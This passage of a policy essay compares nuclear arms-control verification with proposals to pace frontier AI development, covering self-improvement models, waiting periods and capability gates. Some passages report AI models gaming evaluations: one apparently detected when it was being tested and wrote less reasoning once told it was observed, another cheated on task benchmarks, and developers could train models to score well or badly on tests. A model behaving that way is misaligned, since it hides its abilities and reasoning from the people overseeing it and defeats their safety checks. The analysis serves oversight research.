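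The study also explains why random error is less useful to a cheater than it seems. Most seismologists thought the true yield of a Soviet test would be within a factor of 1.5 of their estimate 95 times in 100. At that accuracy, they would estimate a 225-kiloton test at below 150 kilotons only about one time in 40. A cheater couldn't know in advance which test would be underestimated that badly, and each further test would add to the risk of exposure. The geological error was worse because it skewed every estimate in the same direction. To remove it, seismologists needed to record an explosion of known size at the Soviet site.

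Under the treaty's original protocol, the two sides would exchange geological data and the yields of some past or new tests, but only after ratification. The Senate held back ratification partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. Many experts also saw little value in yields reported by the Soviet Union itself.

The two governments overcame this with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Technicians from both countries had been working together in Nevada since April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The American explosion was on 17 August and the Soviet one on 14 September. The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushed and shorted the cable as it spread, and how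 fast this happened gave the yield.

Seismologists made their own estimates of the Soviet explosion's yield. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) put it at 113 kilotons, and *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) put it at 118. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, the joint experiment made it possible to agree on a new protocol and so ratify the treaty. The protocol provided for on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons and, for those above 50, measurement near the explosion, as in the experiment. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed, though both countries had said since 1976 that they would observe the limit.

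Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification tools, cites the joint experiment as a model in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The firm has a commercial interest in verification, but the idea is good. Two governments could train a model together, run their own tests on it and see how far their measurements disagree. They would have to repeat the exercise often. A correction for the rock under a test site lasts for decades because the rock does not change, but AI methods change every year, and a developer can train a model to score well or badly on a test it expects.

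The treaty's rule on small errors would be easier to copy. The two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. An AI agreement with a similar rule would be less likely to collapse over one bad measurement.

### One treaty that emptied a category and one that counted

The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, so any such missile found after the deadline was a breach. START I reduced long-range nuclear weapons but left thousands in place, so an inspector who found a missile still had to check whether the country had declared it.

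START I required each side to report where all its missiles were and to keep the list up to date. Inspectors then visited declared sites, up to a yearly quota, and mostly counted and measured what was there. Serial numbers made it harder to swap one missile for another. Baker points out that detailed declarations help even when they are false, because inspectors can disprove the number for a single base with one visit, whereas to disprove a national total they would need to know about many bases.

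The INF ban also took work to verify. Each country could post 30 monitors outside a factory in the other, with a fence, scales and sometimes an X-ray scanner, to check that no forbidden missiles were leaving. New START, the 2010 successor to START, dropped this kind of monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. The INF ban was easier to verify than START in one respect, because a country would have had to test the forbidden missiles at forbidden ranges to maintain or improve them. Watching flight tests might therefore have been enough to reveal a breach.

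Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems, including those of INF, START I and New START, have had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record is encouraging, but it leaves out any violations that went undiscovered. Detection also didn't keep the INF Treaty in force, as the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

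Inspectors verifying an AI agreement could use START's methods on chips, which are physical objects with serial numbers and fixed locations. Software is much harder to count because someone can copy a trained model in minutes and leave the original in place.

### Iran's centrifuge research

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited research as well as equipment. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to the low level used in reactor fuel or the high level used in bombs. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1, for ten years. Iran could also test four advanced models with uranium, in small numbers and without accumulating enriched uranium. After eight and a half years, it could start testing groups of up to 30 of the two most advanced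 models, the IR-6 and IR-8.

American negotiators based the limits on a target for breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. They wanted to lengthen it from two or three months to about a year to give other governments time to respond. Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges Iran has, how well they work and how much enriched uranium it starts with, so the deal had to limit all three. If a new centrifuge did five times the work of an old one (an invented figure), 1,000 new ones could replace 5,000 old ones. A limit only on the number of centrifuges would then have failed in the same way as the 1972 limit on launchers.

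President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. From 2019 Iran gradually broke the deal's limits and installed many advanced centrifuges. By 2022 American officials estimated its breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at weeks. A new agreement could have required Iran to dismantle the advanced centrifuges and send its uranium abroad, but Iranian engineers would still have known how to build and run them. Negotiators would therefore have needed tighter limits than those of 2015 to restore a full year of breakout time.

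Knowledge from AI research would be as hard to take back after an agreement ended as Iran's knowledge of centrifuge design. A company could also use it sooner, on chips it already owns, whereas Iran had to manufacture and install thousands of centrifuges before its new designs made much difference.

### How much of this carries over to AI

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that governments managed with nuclear weapons. His conclusion covers only rules on training models with large numbers of specialized chips, not limits on algorithms. Inspectors would check compliance through mechanisms built into the chips. The conclusion depends on affordable methods for inspecting hardware without exposing secrets.

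He also recommends starting with a small, incomplete system that governments can expand later. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. In the early 1990s Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons in secret facilities while international inspectors concentrated on its declared sites. Governments then gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider powers, although it still finds suspicious sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies. This history is a good reason to begin AI inspections early. But nuclear inspectors learned from a near miss, and the first serious failure of an AI agreement might do more harm.

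Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations, is more pessimistic in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. He thinks AI governance can borrow red lines, declared thresholds and crisis channels from nuclear arms control, but not its means of enforcement. A warhead program needs rare materials and visible facilities, whereas AI depends on data, algorithms, compute and talent spread across the world economy. He cites the advanced chips that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produced for Huawei despite American export controls. The United States imposed those controls without China's consent, so the example is weak evidence about a treaty that China had signed and opened its data centers to verify. Amir's argument is about right for algorithms but overstated for large clusters of chips. He recommends that governments pursue restraints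 that benefit each side whatever the other does, such as human control over lethal force, but these would not slow AI development.

The speed of AI progress causes a further problem that nuclear inspectors didn't have. The IAEA times its inspections, usually every one, three or twelve months, to catch missing material before a state could finish a weapon. It also uses fixed amounts, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium for one bomb. Critics think some of these amounts are several times too high, but the true amounts are fixed by physics. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell that fast, inspectors who began by looking for 8 kilograms would be looking for less than 1 kilogram after two years and about 300 grams after three. An AI treaty would need a way to lower its thresholds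 every few months without renegotiating each time.

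## Why self-improving AI makes a steady speed hard to hold

Negotiators can write a timetable for lowering an agreement's thresholds only if they can predict how fast AI will improve. Recursive self-improvement makes that speed harder to predict. Engineers use their company's current model to find better training methods, use those methods to train a better model, and then use the new model for the next round of research. If each model speeds up the work on its successor, the rounds get shorter, and a rule that kept the speed steady in one round will be too loose in the next.

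### An equation for the speed of progress

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes this loop with one equation, which he uses to study an agreement between two countries:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

F is again the capability of a company's best model, but here it runs from 0, where AI can do all the engineering in machine learning, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The other symbols are:

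- dF/dt: the speed, or how much F rises per month.
- φ(F): research productivity, or how fast research goes with a model of capability F and a given amount of compute.
- K: all the compute the company runs.
- x: the share of K that the company uses for capability research. It uses the rest to serve customers and for safety research.

The power of 0.5 is a square root, so a company needs four times as much research compute to go twice as fast.

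In Gan's scenario, compute (K) doubles every six months, half of it goes to capability research, and research productivity (φ) rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. At full speed, F takes 18 months to reach 1, and about 15 of those months pass before it reaches 0.5. Gan's formula for the path gives 11 months for the first quarter of the range and one month for the last. By the end, F is rising 28 times as fast as at the start, because the models have made research ten times as productive and the growth in compute has multiplied the speed by another 2.8.

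The halfway mark depends on Gan's choice of scale, on which each equal step in F multiplies research productivity by the same factor. Measured directly, research productivity in this scenario takes 15 months to rise about 3.2-fold, then three months to rise 3.2-fold again.

The 18 months is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, and Gan assumed the tenfold rise and the square root. He reports that the project's median forecasts for this range run from 9 to 18 months, while the most cautious 90th percentile is 15.5 years. The late speedup doesn't depend much on the total, though. If the range takes 36 months instead of 18, the same formula still gives only about four months for the second half.

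### What this does to a fixed rule

Suppose a regulator makes the company halve the share of its compute that goes to research. The square root of one half is about 0.71, so the company still moves at about 71% of its earlier speed. If its total compute doubles every six months, then after six months it has as much research compute as it had before the cut. It is then moving at least as fast as it was at the start, though slower than it would have been without the rule.

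*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) similarly argues that a company that starts a year late can follow the full-speed path month for month with one eighth of its compute instead of one half.

The equation also shows how several fixed rules would work out over the whole range:

| Rule for capability research | Months from F = 0 to 1 | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 50% of compute | 18 | 15 | 3 |
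| Share halved to 25% | 22 | 19 | 3 |
| Share cut to 5% | 33 | 29 | 4 |
| Research compute frozen at its starting amount | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| Speed frozen at its starting value | 81 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

The 5% share comes from a proposal by the AI Futures Project, which suggests, as an example, that companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5%. In Gan's scenario, the 5% share adds 15 months, but 14 of them come in the first half, when the models are weaker. Safety researchers could use that time, and much of what they learned would probably apply to later models. But the final stretch, where Gan places three quarters of the risk of catastrophe, would still last only four months.

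To hold the speed constant, a regulator has to cancel the tenfold rise in productivity. Because speed varies with the square root of research compute, this means cutting research compute a hundredfold. At the starting speed, the company would take 81 months to cover a range it could have covered in 18. A rule that kept progress at its current speed would therefore be a severe restriction, and people who propose one should say so.

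Keeping to such a rule would also get harder over time. After two years, the company could use only about a quarter of its original research compute. By then its total compute would be 16 times as large, so the share for capability research would have fallen from 50% to 0.8%. If the company went back to 50%, it would progress about eight times as fast as the limit allowed. The other chips would be serving customers and running safety research, but the company could reassign them much faster than it could build a data center.

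Inspections at the intervals used for nuclear material would come too late. If a company secretly ran at full speed and inspectors could somehow measure its best model, yearly inspectors would find F at 0.29 on their first visit, and F would reach 1 six months before their second. Inspectors who came every three months would find F at 0.49 in month 15 and at 1 in month 18. Even with monthly visits, F would cover the last quarter of its range between two inspections.

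Small errors in counting compute would also matter more toward the end. If inspectors overlook a cluster with 1% as much compute as the company originally used for capability research, the extra chips raise the company's speed by half a percent at the start. Once the allowance has fallen a hundredfold, the same cluster doubles the company's research compute and raises its speed by 41%. An error in measuring capability has a similar effect under a rule that sets the allowance from F. If inspectors read F as 0.05 lower than it is, they allow about 26% too much research compute, and the company goes 12% too fast.

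### Diminishing returns

All of this assumes that better models make research much more productive. If φ stayed flat and F crossed the range in 18 months through compute growth alone, the first half would take about 11 months and the second about seven. Progress would still accelerate, but less sharply near the end.

One reason to expect a weaker loop is that good ideas get harder to find. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave an example in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. An AI that does research writes three papers in three months, and the findings double the efficiency of its own software, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and progress speeds up. If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows down. In general, progress slows down if each doubling takes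 more than twice as much work as the one before.

Davidson cited an analysis of image-recognition algorithms by the research institute Epoch AI, in which the second doubling took slightly less than twice the effort of the first. He called the data very noisy and the result borderline. Image recognition is also a narrow field, so this is weak evidence about AI research as a whole.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a more general test. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips. Their condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%:

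a + b × c > 1

Here, a is how much faster researchers improve algorithms when existing algorithms are 1% more efficient. It is below 1 when the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. b is how much faster algorithms improve when AI is 1% more capable, and c is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms are 1% more efficient. With invented values of a = 0.3, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5, a + bc is 0.7 and the acceleration fades. If b doubles to 1.6, a + bc is 1.1 and the acceleration becomes self-reinforcing. Cunningham and colleagues think it may be possible to measure b without fully understanding what AI capability is, although nobody has yet measured it well.

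Gan's equation doesn't help settle this, because he assumes a strong loop. The speed in his scenario rises tenfold even with research compute frozen.

### The dispute over compute for experiments

A company with millions of AI systems doing research would still have to test their ideas on chips. Davidson considered this the strongest objection to very rapid acceleration. Companies already spend heavily on experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. On the most extreme version of this objection, no amount of extra thinking would make progress more than two or three times as fast.

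Davidson replied that clever researchers could get more out of each experiment. They could catch faults in the code beforehand, stop a run once the answer was clear and study the results more carefully. They could also work on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better prompts and tools. These savings are real, but some have a limit, since a company that wastes half its experiments can at most double its output by wasting none.

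He has a stronger answer to another bottleneck, the months it takes to train a new model. If AI researchers had made training 10,000 times more efficient, a company could train for one month instead of three and still gain more than 3,000-fold.

The central question in the dispute is whether AI labor can substitute for chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute. If companies switch easily from one to the other when prices change, plentiful AI labor could make up for scarce chips. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

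How well a pace limit works depends on whether experiments are the bottleneck in AI research. In Gan's equation, a model that is ten times as productive makes research ten times as fast, however few chips are left for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, the speedup would be much smaller, and halving research compute would cut the speed by up to 50%, instead of the 29% in Gan's equation. Some people doubt that AI can accelerate its own development because of this bottleneck, but it is also a good reason to think that a cap on research compute would be effective.

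An acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose training has two steps that each take half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Total compute still falls by only about half, and further progress depends on improving the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI is likely to help more with tasks whose results are easy to check. They also think AI could become much better at optimizing algorithms without improving as fast at most other work. Inspectors who measured only coding and optimization would then report a breach that hardly showed in the model's other abilities, while inspectors who measured only general ability might miss the acceleration.

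### What the evidence of 2026 shows

Most of the direct evidence comes from AI companies. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as without AI. The company suspects this is somewhat too high as well.

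Figures from OpenAI have the same limitation. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the daily cost of the median researcher's coding-agent use rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. The rise shows that researchers found the agents worth using, but it doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's models improved. Still, OpenAI's leaders take the acceleration seriously. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist said he hoped the industry would slow down.

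Controlled tests are more informative, but two similar ones support different conclusions. In one, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

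METR ran a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had already made the training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% speedup takes very roughly 16 hours of human work. According to The Decoder, METR gave six AI models this highly optimized code and up to $10,000 each, and AI agents have so far made only small contributions.

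The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's test started with more easy gains left to find. A person can find large gains in it within a day, whereas people had already found the easy ones in the speedrun. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, starting from the common complaint that agents take only the low-hanging fruit. Engineers at frontier companies have presumably been optimizing their main training code for years, so the speedrun is probably the better guide to how much agents can improve it. But new methods bring new, unoptimized code, and agents may help a great deal with that.

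Choosing what to work on is the part of research where people still do better than AI. Anthropic tested this with 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. Anthropic's best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison isn't fair, as Anthropic says, because it picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so the rise over five months is more informative than either score.

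In another experiment, AI agents spent a combined 800 hours working on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

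Anthropic argues that its evidence implies compounding acceleration even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, but this doesn't follow. If choosing directions takes researchers 5% of their time and AI does everything else instantly, they could work 20 times as fast, but they would stay at that speed until something made the choosing faster. Limited compute for experiments would probably keep them well short of a 20-fold speedup.

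Evidence about the overall pace is mixed. Fist and Khan note that Anthropic's measurements suggest its recent Mythos models are on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent index of capabilities showed no recent speedup as of August. If Gan's square-root relationship between research compute and pace is about right, a regulator would have to cut research compute to about a quarter to cancel even the near-doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR attributed to AI in November, which is much smaller than Gan's tenfold rise.

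Cunningham and colleagues have roughly estimated whether the loop can sustain itself. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index. For the acceleration to be self-sustaining, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the gains that AI engineers report, they estimate an increase of about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of about 2.4 and 15% to about 4.0. On this estimate, the loop speeds up AI research, but it would not keep accelerating without more staff and chips.

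I would not put much weight on the exact gap between 9% and 15%. The lower figure depends on what engineers say about their own productivity, and if they exaggerate, the true figure is lower still. But Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the figure has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, which seems right. The loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but nobody has good grounds for saying it won't be in a year or two.

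### If the loop proves weak

A pace limit would be much easier to maintain if better models did little to speed up research. With φ flat, a regulator could hold the speed constant by freezing research compute at its starting amount. That amount would be a shrinking share of the company's compute, halving every six months as the total grew. F would rise by the same amount every month, so a late or slightly wrong inspection would do no more damage at the end than at the beginning. If ideas also became harder to find, progress under the freeze would slow, and companies would ask for more research compute to reach the permitted speed.

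The freeze would also interrupt a slower feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Companies could still buy the chips, but they could not use them to develop stronger models.

A weak self-improvement loop would also weaken the case for a limit. Recursive self-improvement was one of Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind, and without it he would have to rely mainly on the danger from swarms of agents.

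An agreement could start with a fixed cap on research compute and tighten it if the self-improvement loop grew stronger, but it would be hard to choose what should trigger the change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop somewhat like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that is above 1 when improvements build on one another from one development cycle to the next. In that model, the number can pass 1 at any level of capability, and rising research difficulty can later end the amplification. A trigger based on a benchmark score could therefore tighten the cap years too early or too late.

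A better trigger would be how much AI contributes to research. To measure this, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI models as researchers, which would be the most direct measure of how much of the work AI has taken over.

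## Waiting periods and capability gates

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a waiting period before the newest models could be used in AI research. AI companies have for years used models for routine help, such as writing code that filters data, so a law has to draw a line somewhere between that and full recursive self-improvement. Amodei's proposal would draw it based on how new a model is, so a regulator would not need to measure how much the model contributes to research.

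### The proposed wait and Anthropic's own rule

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the proposed rule, which would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on any frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities". A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. It would also give people time to study a new model before it starts shaping its successors.

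Anthropic's own waiting period lasts 14 days and applies to each newly trained model that advances the frontier. During that time the company will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but it may use it for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

Anthropic has separately delayed its next pretraining run from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 others are moving. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make it harder to steal their weights, the learned values that make up a model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the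 leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. This costs the company sales, but staff can still use the models internally.

No other developer appears to have adopted a waiting period as of 4 December 2026. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei within hours, but they proposed capability thresholds instead of waiting periods. Altman had already discussed three pacing proposals with his staff in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, which says the frontier developers are unlikely to agree on one easily.

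### How many generations fit into a year

Suppose that each generation of models must help build the next. If the wait lasts D days and building a model takes B days, a company can complete at most 365 / (D + B) generations a year:

| Wait | Building takes no time | Building takes seven days |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 52 |
| 14 days | 26 | 17 |
| 60 days | 6 | 5 |
| 90 days | 4 | 4 |

A seven-day build is far faster than anything companies do now, so these figures are upper limits for a future in which AI does most of the development work. Even Anthropic's 14-day wait would then remove two thirds of the generations. At today's slower pace, the same rule would remove far fewer.

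A waiting period doesn't limit how much capability increases with each generation. In a hypothetical case with four generations a year, capability grows about fivefold if each generation is 1.5 times as capable as the last, and 81-fold if each is three times as capable. The rule may even encourage larger increases, since a company must wait just as long for a small improvement as for a large one.

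Developers can also keep using older models while the new one waits. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Amodei had hoped that pacing would give alignment research an extra year or two, which is about three to six times as long as the 126-day delay.

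Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, gets similar results. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, he expects delays of about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Since both analyses use the same forecasting model, their agreement is only weak evidence that the model is right.

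Gan's equation for the speed of progress gives a smaller delay. If research always uses a model that is two months old, F takes about 20.6 months to go from 0 to 1 instead of 18. Nearly half of the extra time comes after F passes 0.5. Cutting the research share of compute to 5% adds 15 months, but almost all of them come before that point. A wait therefore adds less time than a deep cut in compute, but a larger share of that time comes when the models are strongest.

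A longer wait would help more. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests six months as a stopgap. If the total delay stayed at about twice the length of the wait, as in Gould and Bostock's result for 60 days, it would be roughly a year. Westover also suggests a ban on using any model made after January 2026 to do AI research, which amounts to a wait that gets longer every day. In Gan's equation, holding the research model at F = 0 while compute keeps growing stretches the 18 months to about 30, and the second half takes nine months instead of three. The company could still train and sell better models, but it would have to do its research with an old one, and the temptation to cheat would grow as the gap between the old and new models widened.

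Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei concedes that smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. The true effect is probably between three days and six weeks. It depends on how much a company learns from a full-size run that it couldn't learn from small experiments, and outsiders have little evidence about that.

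### Objections to the waits

*Same Song, New Ticker*, by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Outsiders won't see the day pretraining starts either. Anthropic's 26 October prospectus for its public share sale had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something. But no inspector can check a delay against a private plan, because a company can always plan an early date and then postpone it. A legal waiting period would be easier to check because it would start when training ends, and training leaves computer logs.

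The law would still have to define when training ends. A company could declare a half-finished model complete and spend the waiting period on post-training that it would have done anyway. It could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If "significantly greater" meant 10% better than the previous model, eight steps of 9% each would nearly double capability without triggering the rule. To prevent this, regulators should compare each new model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

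Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability work and the safety work it exempts. Much research is both. For example, a tool that finds faults in training runs may make the next model safer and more capable. Yet without an exemption, safety researchers could not work with the strongest model just when they most need to understand it. A stricter law could let people study the new model but bar it from doing research itself, even on safety. That rule would be easier to check, especially for an evaluator inside the company, but researchers would lose the model's help with alignment.

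The agency's power to lengthen the wait partly answers the complaint that 60 days is too short, but some critics object to that power. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and shut out competitors (quoted in Freedom Bunker). Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process for blocking models, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. A maximum extension and a right of appeal would also limit the agency's discretion over the wait. A fixed wait gives officials less discretion than most regulation does, and it doesn't affect companies far from the frontier. The worry that large companies will shut out competitors is more serious for a small company about to reach the frontier.

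Rivals who do not wait could overtake those who do. A law would solve this problem among American companies but not with China. If a 60-day wait really delayed the United States by 126 days and Chinese companies did not slow down, the United States would lose about four months of its lead, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts at six or seven months.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they depend on American progress. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. It concludes that if compute or the use of AI in AI research were restricted, the United States would lose a sizable part of its lead but probably not all of it. This seems plausible for a wait of a few months but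 less convincing for one that lasts years, since Chinese companies would have time to do more of the research themselves.

### Gates that depend on a safety case

A company can satisfy a waiting period just by waiting, but to pass a capability gate it has to demonstrate something about its model. In the most widely discussed version, the company writes a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. Outside assessors then decide whether the argument is convincing. If it isn't, the company must halt development until it has addressed their concerns.

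Westover's main objection is that nobody knows how to write a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to rely on judgment while companies and investors pressed them to approve models. He expects that they would approve dangerous ones. He also worries that, without a clear standard, assessors could treat one company more leniently than another.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gives some support to this objection. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, recounts that the model could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, so good behavior in the tests proved little. When researchers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.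 But these testers had no power to stop the release. A law could require assessors to refuse approval when they can't determine whether a model is safe, which would have kept Astra inside the company. Westover would presumably reply that such a strict rule would not survive for long under commercial pressure.

A company that fails can also revise its safety case and try again. If assessors wrongly accept one safety case in ten, and each decision is independent, a company that submits five different cases for the same dangerous model has a 41% chance of getting it through. The real chance may be lower because assessors would learn from each failed attempt, but the law should still require the company to explain what has changed in the model, not only in the argument.

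In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi makes a related complaint about the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. He values the reports companies already publish, but doubts anyone could specify one that would be hard for a determined company to game. Lifland also sees many problems with letting a government block models, but would still give it the power because he thinks the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

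Even a perfect safety test would miss some dangers if it covered only deployment. For example, thieves could steal a company's methods before it had built anything dangerous. Westover compares relying on gates to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He adds that other countries will find a promise to stop later hard to believe, whereas a company that slows down now visibly gives something up. These are good reasons to combine gates with waiting periods rather than rely on gates alone. The waiting period would slow progress even when the assessors were wrong, and the gate could stop a model that no fixed wait would make safe.

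### Gates that depend on a measurement

Instead of judging arguments, assessors could measure capability and compare it with a schedule. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when companies develop AI above a specified level, and this option comes closest to that. It would also limit F directly, but the parties would need a measurement they all accept.

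One candidate measure for a capability gate is METR's time horizon. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR's June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if evaluators count runs in which the model cheats as failures, 71 hours if they leave those runs out, and more than 270 hours if they count them as successes.

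The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is more than four and a half doublings. If an agreement let the horizon double every four months, that gap would equal over 18 months of permitted progress. Using the same test runs, one government could accuse the company of a gross breach while another found it exactly on schedule.

When a model cheats on a test, neither counting the run as a success nor counting it as a failure is clearly right. Counting it as a success exaggerates the model's skill, since the model hasn't shown that it can do the task honestly. Counting it as a failure would make the model look weaker and leave its developer more room under the limit, which would reward developers whose models cheat. The parties would have to choose a scoring rule before anyone knew whom it would favor, and they should probably treat frequent cheating as a separate reason to stop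 a model.

The time horizon would also make it hard for negotiators to decide where to put a gate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used it to forecast when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They found it unclear what horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon does.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index might suit a limit better because it combines many tests, so a dispute over one of them affects the total less. An agreement could allow a fixed number of points a year. But the limit would have to be quite low to control self-improvement. If each point makes AI research about 9% more productive, as Cunningham and colleagues very roughly estimated, an allowance of 15 points would let research productivity grow about 3.6-fold in a year, and five points would let it grow about 1.5-fold.

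Measurement error would limit how often anyone could enforce such a rule. If the error were two points, to take an illustrative figure, inspectors could check an annual allowance of 15 points reasonably well. The equivalent monthly allowance would be 1.25 points, less than the error. Yearly checks, however, would be too slow if AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Inspectors would also have to test models that companies keep for internal use, with questions that developers had not trained the models on.

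OpenAI's leaders prefer to base thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

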